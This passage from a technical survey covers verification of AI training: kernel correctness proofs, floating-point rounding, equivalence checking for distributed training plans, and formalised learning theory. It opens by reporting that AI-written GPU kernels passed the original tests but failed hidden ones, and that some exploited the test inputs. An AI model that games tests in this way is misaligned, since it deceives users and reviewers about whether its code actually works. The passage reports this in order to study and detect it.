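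The team added hidden tests that multiplied the original inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 14% of the problems, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. GPT-5.5's average speed relative to PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, although most of that drop came from running PyTorch in a faster hardware mode. An audit of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch found four that exploited the test inputs in ways the hidden tests had missed.

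A proof would have ruled out the ReLU trick, but it can't fix a flawed task. One KernelBench problem replaces all positive numbers with zero and later does the same to all negative numbers. A kernel that writes zeros without computing anything is therefore correct for all ordinary numbers, so Zhang and colleagues had to drop the problem.

In another failure, which involved no trick, GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula needs fewer passes over the data than averaging the squared distances from the mean. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but it reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger and 0.089 when they were a hundred times smaller. A proof over the reals would have accepted this kernel, because the two formulas give the same result for all real numbers.

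### Real numbers and machine numbers

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100,000,000, the available numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The order of additions therefore affects the result. On a GPU, that order can depend on which threads finish first, and it changes when developers divide a sum differently among chips. The variance kernel also failed because of rounding. It subtracted two nearly equal numbers, which left mostly rounding error.

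Small weight updates can vanish in the same way. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 8 significant binary digits, so subtracting 0.001 from a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. This is presumably why the K2 team added up its gradients in 32-bit numbers.

A proof over the reals doesn't cover overflow either. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. For scores of 100 and 99, the first probability should be about 0.73. But e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores infinity, divides infinity by infinity, and gets NaN ("not a number"). Subtracting the largest score from all of them first avoids the overflow, but the two versions are equal over the reals, so a proof of correctness over the reals would hold for both.

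One could run everything in an arithmetic that Lean defines bit by bit. George and colleagues tried this for one stage of a search for a neural-network controller. That stage took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

### Proving that two floating-point programs agree

It is more practical to run the kernel on the GPU as usual and reason about its 32-bit arithmetic in a proof. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had AI models write kernels for 30 KernelBench problems and then prove two things about each kernel.

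The first was that the kernel gives the same 32-bit results as the PyTorch program. Fixed translators, rather than an AI model, turn both programs into Lean. An SMT solver then tries to prove them equal, and if it fails, an AI agent can continue the proof. The translation replaces the kernel's parallel threads with a sequential program, which is valid only if the threads don't interfere with each other.

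The second proof covers that condition. Suppose one thread adds 3 to a shared total of 10 while another adds 4. If both read the total before either writes, the result is 13 or 14 instead of 17. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, rules out such data races by tracking permissions. A thread needs full permission for a memory location to write to it and a fraction of that permission to read it. The fractions for a location can't add up to more than one, so no other thread can read or write the location while one thread is writing to it.

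Claude Opus 5 proved equality for all 30 problems and GPT-5.6 Terra for 18. Each model proved safety for 23. Opus proved both properties for the same kernel on 22 problems, and GPT did so on 11. A missing proof didn't necessarily mean the kernel had a bug. One matrix-multiplication kernel was safe from the start, but VerCors could confirm this only after the model specified the array sizes.

Some rejected kernels did differ from the specification. One ReLU kernel returned −0 where PyTorch returns +0 (floating-point arithmetic has both), which would rarely matter. More seriously, a softmax kernel from GPT-5.6 Terra used a maximum function that ignores NaN, which is often the first sign that a calculation has gone wrong. PyTorch's version passes NaN on. The model did not fix the kernel in five attempts.

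Lean has no exact description of how a GPU computes exponentials, so Browne and colleagues leave exp as an undefined symbol in both programs. The proof succeeds if both programs apply exp to the same numbers, whatever exp returns. It therefore assumes that PyTorch and the kernel use the same exp. It also assumes that the SMT solver is correct and that the translation into a sequential program is accurate.

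Exact equality is a demanding specification because it fixes the order of additions in a matrix product, and fast kernels often split up such sums to gain speed. Browne and colleagues were not trying to write fast kernels. Their 30 problems contain only forward computations, so none of the proofs covers a backward pass.

### How large proved rounding bounds become

The alternative is to let the results differ and prove a limit on the difference. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* assumes that rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u of its size, where u = 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers of ordinary size. Adding n numbers, in any order, then gives an error of at most

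((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

The bound on the rounding error is about 24 when adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. It holds for both orders of addition, but it is much larger than the true sum of 1 because the two large numbers increase the bound even though they cancel in the sum.

In a network, each layer can also magnify the errors it receives. The project worked out bounds for a three-layer digit classifier with 512 units in each hidden layer and weights of at most 0.6. If each of 512 inputs to a layer is off by a small amount e, and all the errors push in the same direction, the output can be off by 512 × 0.6 × e, or about 307e. Two such layers magnify an error more than 90,000 times. The project then compared its proved bounds with errors measured in a real training run:

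| Quantity | Proved bound on the error | Measured error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final scores for the ten digits | 5,100 | 0.000016 |
| Gradient with respect to those scores | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| A last-layer weight after one step | 1.25 | 0.0000000075 |

The first bound is too large to show that rounding leaves the predicted digit unchanged, and the third is twice the size of the largest weight. The second is tighter because it assumes that rounding has moved the scores only slightly, an assumption the project checks by measurement. The proofs must assume the worst case at every layer, although real errors partly cancel. Bounds calculated from the actual numbers in a run, rather than the largest possible ones, could be much tighter.

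Rounding bounds can still support useful theorems. The project proves that a training step lowers the loss even with an inexact gradient, if the error is small enough. When the error is smaller than the gradient itself, the direction opposite the computed gradient still points downhill, so a small enough step that way reduces the loss. The theorem needs a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, and the project proves an explicit one for a simple linear classifier. TorchLean now has rounding bounds for a transformer block, the repeating unit of most language models, but the user must supply bounds on the weights and the intermediate values.

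The table's bounds apply to a single training step, but the largest K2 model took 450,000 steps. Each step starts from weights that earlier rounding has already changed, so worst-case bounds on the final weights would be even looser.

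## Proofs that training on thousands of chips matches the intended model

A training step can be wrong even if every kernel is correct, because the chips also have to divide the work and combine their results correctly. Developers of large models usually mix three ways of doing this.

In data parallelism, each worker (a chip or a group of chips) has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The workers then combine their gradients. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication. For example, to multiply the row (1, 2, 3, 4) by the column (5, 6, 7, 8), one chip can compute 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and another 3 × 7 + 4 × 8 = 53. An operation called all-reduce then adds these partial sums and gives both chips the total, 70. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers. The batch passes through them in small portions, so the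 early layers can start on the next portion while the later layers process the previous one.

If a programmer leaves out the all-reduce, one chip continues with 17 and the other with 53. Each is a single number, like 70, so the program doesn't crash.

### How the loss can fall while training is wrong

Splitting a batch across workers can make even a simple average wrong. Suppose one worker has a single token with a loss of 4, and another has three tokens with a loss of 0 each. The true mean is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. If each worker computes its own mean and the program averages the two, it gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The first worker's token then has a weight of one half instead of one quarter, and each of the others has a weight of one sixth. To get the right mean, the program should sum the losses and the token counts separately across all workers, and divide only at the end.

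The wrong average gives too much weight to tokens from workers that received few of them. The loss curve still looks normal because this average also falls when the model's predictions improve.

Faults in dividing the work among chips are common. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 such bugs from the change logs and issue reports of three training frameworks (26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler). In 53 of them, the framework had split or transformed a computation wrongly. Communication between chips was involved in 26 and scheduling in 9, with some bugs in more than one category.

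One Megatron-LM bug affected runs in which several chips share each long text. The code multiplied the loss by the number of those chips to offset part of a later division. But when a user chose to average the loss per token, the program divided by the total number of tokens instead, which didn't cancel the multiplication. With two chips per text, the gradients were twice the correct size. According to Lu and colleagues, users and developers took ten days to reproduce the problem and find its cause. In the year before the fix, people filed more than five issues about the same parts of the code.

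Such faults are hard to test for. A developer can compare the distributed program with a single-chip version, but the two add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ even when the distributed program is correct. The largest models don't fit on one chip, and a smaller test may not trigger the fault.

### Parallelisation equivalence

TrainVerify, the system that Lu and colleagues built, sidesteps rounding by comparing formulas instead of numerical results. Let f be the logical model, which is the training step as a developer would write it for one imaginary chip with unlimited memory. Let g be the execution plan, the full list of computations and communications that each chip performs in one distributed step. The plan is parallelisation-equivalent to the logical model if

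g(x) = f(x) for all inputs x

The wrong average above violates this condition because, for those four losses, f gives 1 and g gives 2. The inputs include the weights as well as the data, so one proof applies to every training step that uses the plan.

The full definition also covers intermediate results. TrainVerify represents both f and g as dataflow graphs, in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries a tensor, or block of numbers, from one operation to the next. Every tensor t in the logical graph has counterparts t₁, …, tₙ in the plan, and these must satisfy

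t(x) = t₁(x) ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ(x)

where ⊕ stands for whatever operation recovers the original. The counterparts may be slices to join, partial sums to add, or identical copies of the whole tensor. A record called the lineage lists which counterparts belong to each tensor and how they fit together.

The graphs come from nnScaler, which automatically divides a program written for one chip across several. TrainVerify gets the logical graph by having nnScaler produce a plan for a single chip. PyTorch normally records only the forward pass, so TrainVerify adds the backward pass, the optimiser's update and the steps that calculate metrics such as the size of the gradient.

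### Catching a missing all-reduce

Suppose two chips share the backward pass of a layer. Let (a, b) be the gradient arriving from the later layers and (p, q) the matching weights. The logical model computes ap + bq. In the plan, the first chip computes ap and the second computes bq, and an all-reduce gives both chips the sum. According to the lineage, each chip should now have a full copy of the logical result. The SMT solver therefore looks for values of a, b, p and q such that

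ap + bq ≠ ap + bq

and finds none. Without the all-reduce, the first chip has only ap, so the solver looks for values such that ap ≠ ap + bq. If all four values are 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. TrainVerify reports a counterexample of this kind, along with the stage of the computation where it occurs. Megatron-LM's developers once had to fix the backward pass of just such a layer.

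For a whole network, the formulas become so long that the solver may fail to reach an answer even when comparing a single number. TrainVerify therefore cuts both graphs into short stages at matching tensors and proves, for each stage, that if the inputs match, so do the outputs. The first stage starts from matching inputs, and later stages take their inputs from earlier ones, so the outputs match through to the end of the training step. Each proof assumes that its stage's inputs match and doesn't have to wait for the earlier proofs, so many stages can be checked in parallel. TrainVerify accepts the plan only if every proof succeeds.

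### Why small matrices are enough

A single stage of a large model can still contain millions of numbers. But a matrix multiplication applies the same formula to every row and column, so TrainVerify checks the formula on much smaller matrices. It looks for the smallest sizes that still give every chip its share of the work and preserve every kind of operation. For instance, the dimension along which a matrix multiplication adds up products must have a length of at least two, because with only one product there would be no addition to check.

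Lu and colleagues prove that two programs that agree on small matrices also agree on large ones if their operations are regular enough. Each output must come from one fixed formula, and the positions of the inputs it uses must depend linearly on the output's own position.

Suppose output i of one program uses input 3i + 1, and output i of the other uses input ci + d. If the programs use the same input for i = 0, then d = 1. If they also use the same input for i = 1, then c = 3, so they use the same input for every i. For a tensor with several dimensions, checking every combination of positions 0 and 1 is enough.

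Sums of different lengths need a separate argument. Suppose two methods of combining numbers agree on every pair, and order and grouping don't affect the result of either method. Each method can combine three numbers by combining the first two and then combining that result with the third, so the methods also agree on any three numbers. By induction, they agree on lists of any length.

Some operations are less regular. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, chosen based on the data. The team had to write special rules for such cases. The trusted base includes these rules and the versions of about 40 operations that the team rewrote for the solver.

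### What TrainVerify achieved, and its limits

Lu and colleagues verified a plan for training Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 8,192 chips. The plan uses 64 copies of the model, each divided into 16 groups of layers, with 8 chips per group. Verification took 8 hours on a single server. It took 9 hours for a plan to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 chips. In an earlier version of the paper, Lu and colleagues reported 47 hours for Llama and 31 for DeepSeek, on a machine that worked on fewer stages at once. Even 47 hours is short compared with the weeks such training takes, and verification doesn't occupy the thousands of chips needed for training.

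The team also recreated 14 real bugs from the three frameworks in small plans, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute. It exposed new bugs in nnScaler too, including one in example code that gives a model the position of each token in a text. Under some plans, nnScaler split the text among several chips but didn't split the table of positions to match. A chip with the second half of a text would therefore have used the positions for the first half.

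A TrainVerify proof lets safety reviewers concentrate on the single-chip program, which is much easier to read than code for thousands of chips. If someone altered the plan so that certain training examples counted double, the proof would fail. But TrainVerify assumes the logical model is correct. If the single-chip program already has the same alteration, both graphs contain it and the proof succeeds.

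The proof also treats all numbers as real numbers, so it can't detect rounding problems. It doesn't cover the kernels, the libraries that carry data between chips, or mistakes in managing memory, such as copying back the updated gradients for only some of the weights. Each proof applies to one plan, so using a different number of chips requires a new proof. The proof also doesn't show that the chips ran the plan.

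Some of the code that TrainVerify checks is a reconstruction. nnScaler calculates the overall size of the gradient in code outside its graph, so TrainVerify adds an equivalent calculation, and the proof covers that version instead of nnScaler's own code. Developers also sometimes depart from the logical model on purpose. DeepSeek-V3's training lets each token use experts on only some of the machines, which reduces communication. TrainVerify can accommodate this by removing the restriction from the plan it checks, but the proof then doesn't cover the restricted plan.

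Megatron-LM doesn't produce the graphs and lineage that TrainVerify needs, so the team could test TrainVerify on Megatron-LM's bugs only by recreating them in nnScaler. Supporting Megatron-LM directly would mean extracting a graph from its code and working out the lineage by hand or with another tool.

### Checking graphs with rewrite rules

An SMT solver may not be needed, because most of the distributed graph looks like the original. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rules about which computations are equal. Its tool, Scalify, puts both graphs into an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions the rules have shown to be equivalent. The graphs match if their outputs end up in the same group.

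Under one rule, if each chip multiplies part of a row by the matching part of a column, the product is a partial sum. Under another, an all-reduce of the partial sums gives the full result. If the plan omits the all-reduce, its output remains a partial sum and is never grouped with the logical output. Scalify then looks for the first operation it couldn't match despite having matched the inputs, and reports the corresponding line of source code.

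Scalify checked Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. This isn't directly comparable with TrainVerify's 8 hours, because Zulkifli and colleagues used graphs for running a finished model, which have no backward pass or optimiser. Their graphs were also for 32 processor cores rather than 8,192 chips. But Scalify does scale better, because it treats all the pieces of a tensor as one object, so adding cores hardly affects the time.

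In return, users have to trust the rules. The team wrote 25 general ones by hand. Scalify may reject a correct plan if a rule is missing, or accept a wrong one if a rule is false. Scalify caught 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in two of Amazon's frameworks.

A bug in one of those frameworks shows why shape checks aren't enough. The code reshaped a tensor without also swapping two of its dimensions. For example, reshaping a table with the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) into three rows of two keeps the numbers in reading order and gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), while swapping its rows and columns gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6). Both results have the right shape, so later operations run on either one.

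Entangle, another checker that compares a distributed model with its sequential version, also relies on hand-written rules. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool designed to generate the rules automatically and to compare programs written by different teams. Emerge takes two versions of a model, one from Hugging Face's Transformers library and one from vLLM, a library built for speed. It runs both on the same input, finds where their values agree to within a small tolerance, and proposes rules that would explain the agreement.

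An SMT solver can prove the simpler rules, but Emerge tests rules about complicated operations, such as a kernel that performs a whole attention computation, on random inputs. A verdict that two models are equivalent may therefore rest partly on tests.

Emerge caught 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new ones. In GPT-2, for example, both libraries ignored a setting for scaling attention scores when the user chose certain fast attention kernels. TrainVerify and Scalify are not designed to find this kind of fault, because it can be in the single-chip version that they take as correct. Emerge and Scalify have so far handled only graphs for running models, so neither has checked a backward pass.

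### Testing against a trusted reference

AI systems have begun to write whole training frameworks, which makes checking such frameworks more pressing. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent built a separate training program for each of seven combinations of model and hardware. The agent first had to reproduce the intermediate results of a trusted framework bit for bit. It could then rearrange the computation for speed, as long as the quality of training stayed the same. The finished programs were 4.7% to 33.2% faster than the frameworks they replaced.

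An exact match is strong evidence, but only for the inputs in that run, and the faster programs no longer have to match exactly. An equivalence proof over the real numbers would suit this later stage, because harmless changes in rounding would not affect it, but it would fail if an all-reduce were missing.

*Plumbline*, Amazon's testing system, compares each part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. To check the data, it rebuilds every row with the model's official formatting rules and tokeniser. Before loading a model, it fills every parameter with NaN, so that any parameter the loader skips is easy to spot. To check the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the exported weights identical to the originals.

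Another check runs one training step on the first few layers of the model and compares the gradient g with a reference gradient r. The reference comes from the model's official implementation, running in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The relative error is

s = ‖g − r‖ / ‖r‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. The check fails if s is more than four times the error that normal variation between runs or lower precision would cause.

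In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some weights received eight times the correct gradient when eight chips shared the work. The chips had already added up their contributions, and then they added the eight identical totals together. Here g = 8r, so s = 7, which is far more than rounding could explain.

In September and October 2026, Amazon's team tested five models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The comparisons with references first revealed 29 of the silent problems. Full training runs, which the team checked for stability, first revealed 21 problems, only one of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the stability checks.

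*Plumbline* groups the problems into seven patterns. The last column below judges whether a proof like TrainVerify's would have caught them.

| Failure pattern | Problems | Silent | Would an equivalence proof catch them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong tokens or loss masks | 12 | 11 | No, they arise before the training step |
| Layers that fail under parallelism, packing or other kernels | 14 | 6 | Some, mainly those due to parallelism |
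| Failures at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 | Few, as most involve memory or kernels |
| Lost or wrong optimiser updates | 7 | 4 | Few, as many involve rounding or settings |
| Wrong state after a restart | 5 | 5 | No, they arise between training steps |
| Errors in converting saved models | 10 | 5 | No, the proof allows any weights |
| Jobs that hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | No, the proof assumes that the plan runs |

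An equivalence proof is good at catching errors like the repeated all-reduce in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The solver would look for a gradient r such that 8r ≠ r, and r = 1 satisfies this. But the same row of the table also includes kernel faults, which the proof doesn't cover, and errors in packing several documents into one sequence, which the proof would miss if the single-chip program made the same mistake. Even if the proof caught everything in that row, it would have found only 6 of the 32 silent problems.

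The other rows contain serious faults. When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, it transposed a matrix in each of the model's 32 experts. The matrices were square, so no shape check failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, and then fell. This plan would still pass an equivalence proof, because the proof holds for all weights, including the wrong ones. The faulty loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash would also pass, because both graphs would receive the same mask as input. That mask left out the token at the end of each reply, so training didn't teach the model to stop.

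In another case, the weights were in a 16-bit format and the updates were so small that rounding left unchanged 92% of the sampled weights that a step would have changed in real-number arithmetic. When training of GLM-5.3-Flash resumed from a checkpoint with part of its training state in ordinary memory, the optimiser's step count was wrong. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, compared with at most 0.02% between repeated uninterrupted runs.

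These numbers probably understate the value of equivalence proofs in general. Amazon's team tested new models soon after frameworks began to support them, when mistakes in formatting and conversion are especially likely. The 79 bugs in the survey by Lu and colleagues show that mistakes in dividing the work among chips are common too.

A proof can also detect faults too small for a test to catch. In the gradient checks that Amazon's team examined, runs with no known defect had errors of up to 3.44 times the noise level, while steps that failed because of a known defect had errors of at least 4.35 times. The test's threshold of four times the noise level lies in this narrow gap, and a smaller fault could pass. An equivalence proof has no such threshold. It also covers the complete plan for thousands of chips, including any fault that appears only at that scale, whereas the gradient check uses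 only the first few layers.

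## Machine-checked theorems about learning algorithms

Correct kernels and a correct execution plan make the program take the training steps its developer intended. Learning theory addresses the separate question of whether those steps lead to a good model. Over the past decade, researchers have proved many of the field's main theorems again in proof assistants. Nearly all of these are algorithm theorems, which concern idealised procedures on exact real numbers.

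### How fast gradient descent converges

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Let F(w) be the average loss over all the data, and let g be the gradient from one batch. A standard theorem about SGD requires F to be smooth, which means that its gradient can't change too abruptly. For some fixed number L,

‖∇F(w) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖ for all weights w and v

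The batch gradients must also be right on average and have bounded variance:

E[g] = ∇F(w) and E‖g − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ σ²

Suppose the learning rate η is at most 1/L. Then the average of E‖∇F(w)‖² over T steps is at most

2(F(w₀) − F\*)/(ηT) + ηLσ²

where w₀ is the starting point and F\* is the lowest possible loss.

The proof adds up the decrease in loss from each step. Smoothness limits how far the loss can curve upwards along a step, so on average a step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇F(w)‖² − (η²/2)Lσ². The total decrease can't exceed F(w₀) − F\*, and rearranging the sum gives the bound. If L and σ² are both 1 and the loss starts 2 above its minimum, a learning rate of 2/√T makes the bound 4/√T. This is 0.04 for 10,000 steps and 0.02 for 40,000, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

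A small gradient means only that the loss is nearly flat. A convex, or bowl-shaped, loss is flat only at the bottom, but the loss of a neural network can also be flat at a poor local minimum or at a saddle point, where it rises in some directions and falls in others.

Training can be impractically slow even when there are no poor local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, 2026) studied tree tensor networks, which are simplified relatives of neural networks. They proved, and checked in Lean, that every local minimum is a global one if the weights are no larger than necessary and the network can represent the target exactly. Yet these networks can represent parity functions, which depend on whether an even or odd number of certain switches are on. Under the usual mathematical model of gradient descent, learning these functions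 takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of switches. Furman and colleagues suggest that extremely flat saddle points cause the slowdown.

Real networks also break the SGD theorem's assumptions. In a toy network with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the curvature in the direction of w₁ is 2w₂², which grows without limit as w₂ grows, so no single L bounds it everywhere. Bounded variance can also be too strong an assumption, and *Convergence Analysis of SGD under Expected Smoothness* replaces it with a condition that lets the noise grow with the loss and the gradient.

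The equation E[g] = ∇F(w) can fail when training reuses data. A model that has just trained on a batch tends to do unusually well on it, so the gradient on that batch is no longer typical. Wang, Li and Yuan (2026), in *ProofLoom*, describe how this issue came up in the Lean formalization of a related method. The published theorem assumed that the gradient estimate was right on average at any fixed point, but its proof applied that assumption at the current weights, which depend on all the earlier batches. This step is valid if each new batch is independent of the earlier ones, and the Lean version had to state that condition and prove that the step follows from it.

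Wang and colleagues also mention a 2026 Lean proof by Ben Cassie that SGD converges when its noise is bounded. New optimisation research increasingly comes with such proofs. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) has a Lean formalisation, and *BFGS on Convex Nonsmooth Functions* (2026) has Lean proofs for all 38 of its numbered statements.

Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, used AI models to find a new gradient method and then checked its convergence theorem in Lean. After N steps from x₀, the squared gradient is at most

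ϖ⁴L²‖x₀ − x\*‖² / (N + 1)⁴

where x\* is a minimiser and ϖ is a constant of about 2.622. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the bound roughly sixteenfold. However, the theorem requires exact gradients and a smooth convex function, and a language model's training has neither.

### From training error to error on new data

A model can do well on its training examples and badly on others. A generalisation bound limits this gap for new examples that come from the same distribution. Let the training error be the share of n independent training examples that a model gets wrong, and let the true error be its probability of getting a new example wrong. For a single model chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives

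P(true error > training error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so it may pick one that happened to be lucky on those examples. Let H be the set of all models that training could produce, and |H| their number. The probability that any of them was this lucky is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

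true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

*Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presents MLCert, a system that proves this bound in Coq. The bound covers every model in H at once, so it holds no matter how training chooses among them. Bagnall and Stewart could therefore train a network in ordinary, unverified TensorFlow and import the result into Coq.

Their network had ten hidden units and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 240,000 images. With 2-bit weights, the whole model took 15,944 bits to describe, so ln|H| is 15,944 × ln 2, or about 11,050, and the bound on the gap is about √(11,050/480,000) = 0.152. The table compares the accuracy the bound guarantees with the accuracy on 40,000 held-out images.

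| Bits per weight | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guaranteed from training data | Guaranteed from test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The 16-bit network was more accurate, but its guarantee from the training data was much weaker because there are far more possible 16-bit networks.

### The bound for a model with 405 billion weights

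A model the size of Llama 3 405B, with 16-bit weights, takes 6.48 trillion bits to describe. That makes ln|H| about 4.5 × 10¹², and any reasonable δ adds almost nothing. Suppose the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and count each token as an independent sample. The bound on the gap is then

√(4.5 × 10¹² / (2 × 15 × 10¹²)) ≈ 0.39

If the model's most likely next token was wrong 40% of the time in training, it could be wrong up to 79% of the time on new text. (The theorem needs errors between 0 and 1, so it applies to the share of wrong predictions, not to the usual training loss, which has no upper limit.)

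But tokens are not independent, since the start of a sentence narrows down the rest. Documents come closer to being independent. If the tokens came from 15 billion documents, the bound becomes

√(4.5 × 10¹² / (2 × 15 × 10⁹)) ≈ 12

An error rate can never exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 22 quadrillion documents.

Compression can give better bounds. If a model can be described in C bits, using a code fixed before anyone saw the data, a similar argument replaces ln|H| with C ln 2. For a bound of 0.05 with 15 billion documents, the description could be at most about 13.5 megabytes, while the uncompressed weights take up 810 gigabytes.

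The compressed model can also be a separate model, called a surrogate. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) starts with a surrogate that has a tight bound on its error, then uses unlabelled data to bound how much the surrogate and the original differ. For example, if the surrogate is wrong on at most 5% of new inputs and the two models disagree on at most 2%, then the original is wrong on at most 7%. This method requires no change to the original model or its training.

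Counting models is wasteful because many of them behave almost identically. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class of models can match random noise. Give each training example xₖ a random sign sₖ, either +1 or −1, and find the function f in the class F whose outputs correlate best with the signs. The complexity Rₙ is the average of this best correlation over all signs and samples:

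Rₙ = E[max over f in F of |(1/n) Σₖ sₖf(xₖ)|]

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved that if the outputs lie between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the average on the sample and the true average is, for every f in the class, at most

2Rₙ + b√(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

The theorem bounds a model's error when f is the model's loss on each example. It also covers infinite classes. For linear predictors, the complexity is at most XW/√n, where X limits the length of the inputs and W the length of the weight vector. With X = 1, W = 10 and a million examples, that is 0.01, however many weights the model has. But a network large enough to match any random signs on its training examples has a complexity of about b. The first term is then about 2b, which is as large as the gap can be.

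Sonoda and colleagues worked on the proofs for more than two years, mostly by hand. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) then formalised sharper tools, which analyse only models close to the best one instead of the whole class. They planned the proofs and had Claude Code write them, which took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced some 30,000 lines of Lean. They tested the tools on linear regression, which is very far from a language model.

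### Value iteration and Q-learning

In the basic theory of reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′) and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less. Value iteration calculates the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from each state. It starts with V₀ = 0 everywhere and repeats the update

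Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′)(R(s, a, s′) + γVₙ(s′))

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, proved in Coq that the estimates converge to the optimal values V\*. Errors in the old estimates affect the new ones only after multiplication by γ, and taking the best action can't magnify them. The largest error therefore shrinks in every round:

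max |Vₙ₊₁ − V\*| ≤ γ max |Vₙ − V\*|

Suppose there is one state, with a reward of 1 at every step, and γ = 0.9. The true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The first four estimates are 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, with errors of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. After 44 rounds, the error is below 1% of its original size.

Vajjha and colleagues were interested in safety-critical systems. Existing methods for keeping a reinforcement-learning agent within formal constraints relied on the learning algorithm without verifying it. As an example, they defined a five-by-five grid in Coq where a turtle collects stars and avoids red squares but moves the wrong way a quarter of the time. Their theorems apply directly to this example.

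Value iteration needs to know every transition probability. Q-learning works from experience instead. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s, and updates it after each step with reward r:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

*Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) proved a general result in Coq as a step towards proving that Q-learning converges. Shangtong Zhang's *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) gave the first formal proof, in Lean, for the commonly used version of the algorithm. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a fixed policy for choosing actions during learning. The policy must be able to reach every state-action pair from every other, without being locked into a regular cycle. If the learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, the estimates converge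 to the optimal values with probability 1.

Zhang argues that such proofs are easy to get wrong on paper and cites a peer-reviewed paper on a related algorithm whose erratum showed that a major result was entirely wrong.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its conditions don't fit language models well. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far. The larger K2 models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and training can visit only a tiny fraction of the states. Developers also usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which update the policy during learning and so change the distribution of the data the model learns from next. Zhang expects that covering these methods would require major changes to his framework.

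### When AI agents write the proofs

Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and finished his project in three months of part-time work, with a lot of help from Gemini and ChatGPT. A single equation about conditional expectations took about 1,000 lines, though a person would find it straightforward. In November 2025, he judged that language models could not have completed the project alone. He thought they were good at proving statements already written in Lean, but could not reliably translate theorems into Lean.

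In September 2026, Wang and colleagues presented ProofLoom, in which AI agents do both. They take a published algorithm, theorem and proof, and build the Lean definitions, the missing background theory and the final proof. Reviewers rated the system's work on 15 tasks at 6.3 out of 7 for textbook results and 6.4 for research papers. The best of six other systems scored 4.9 and 5.0. In total, the agents formalised 33 algorithms in 490,693 lines, with no unfinished steps.

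The work exposed 28 errors or gaps in published sources. One concerns sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Its generalisation theorem assumes that random changes of a certain size to the weights do not lower the average loss. The proof then uses this assumption for smaller changes. For one weight x, Wang and colleagues give the counterexample

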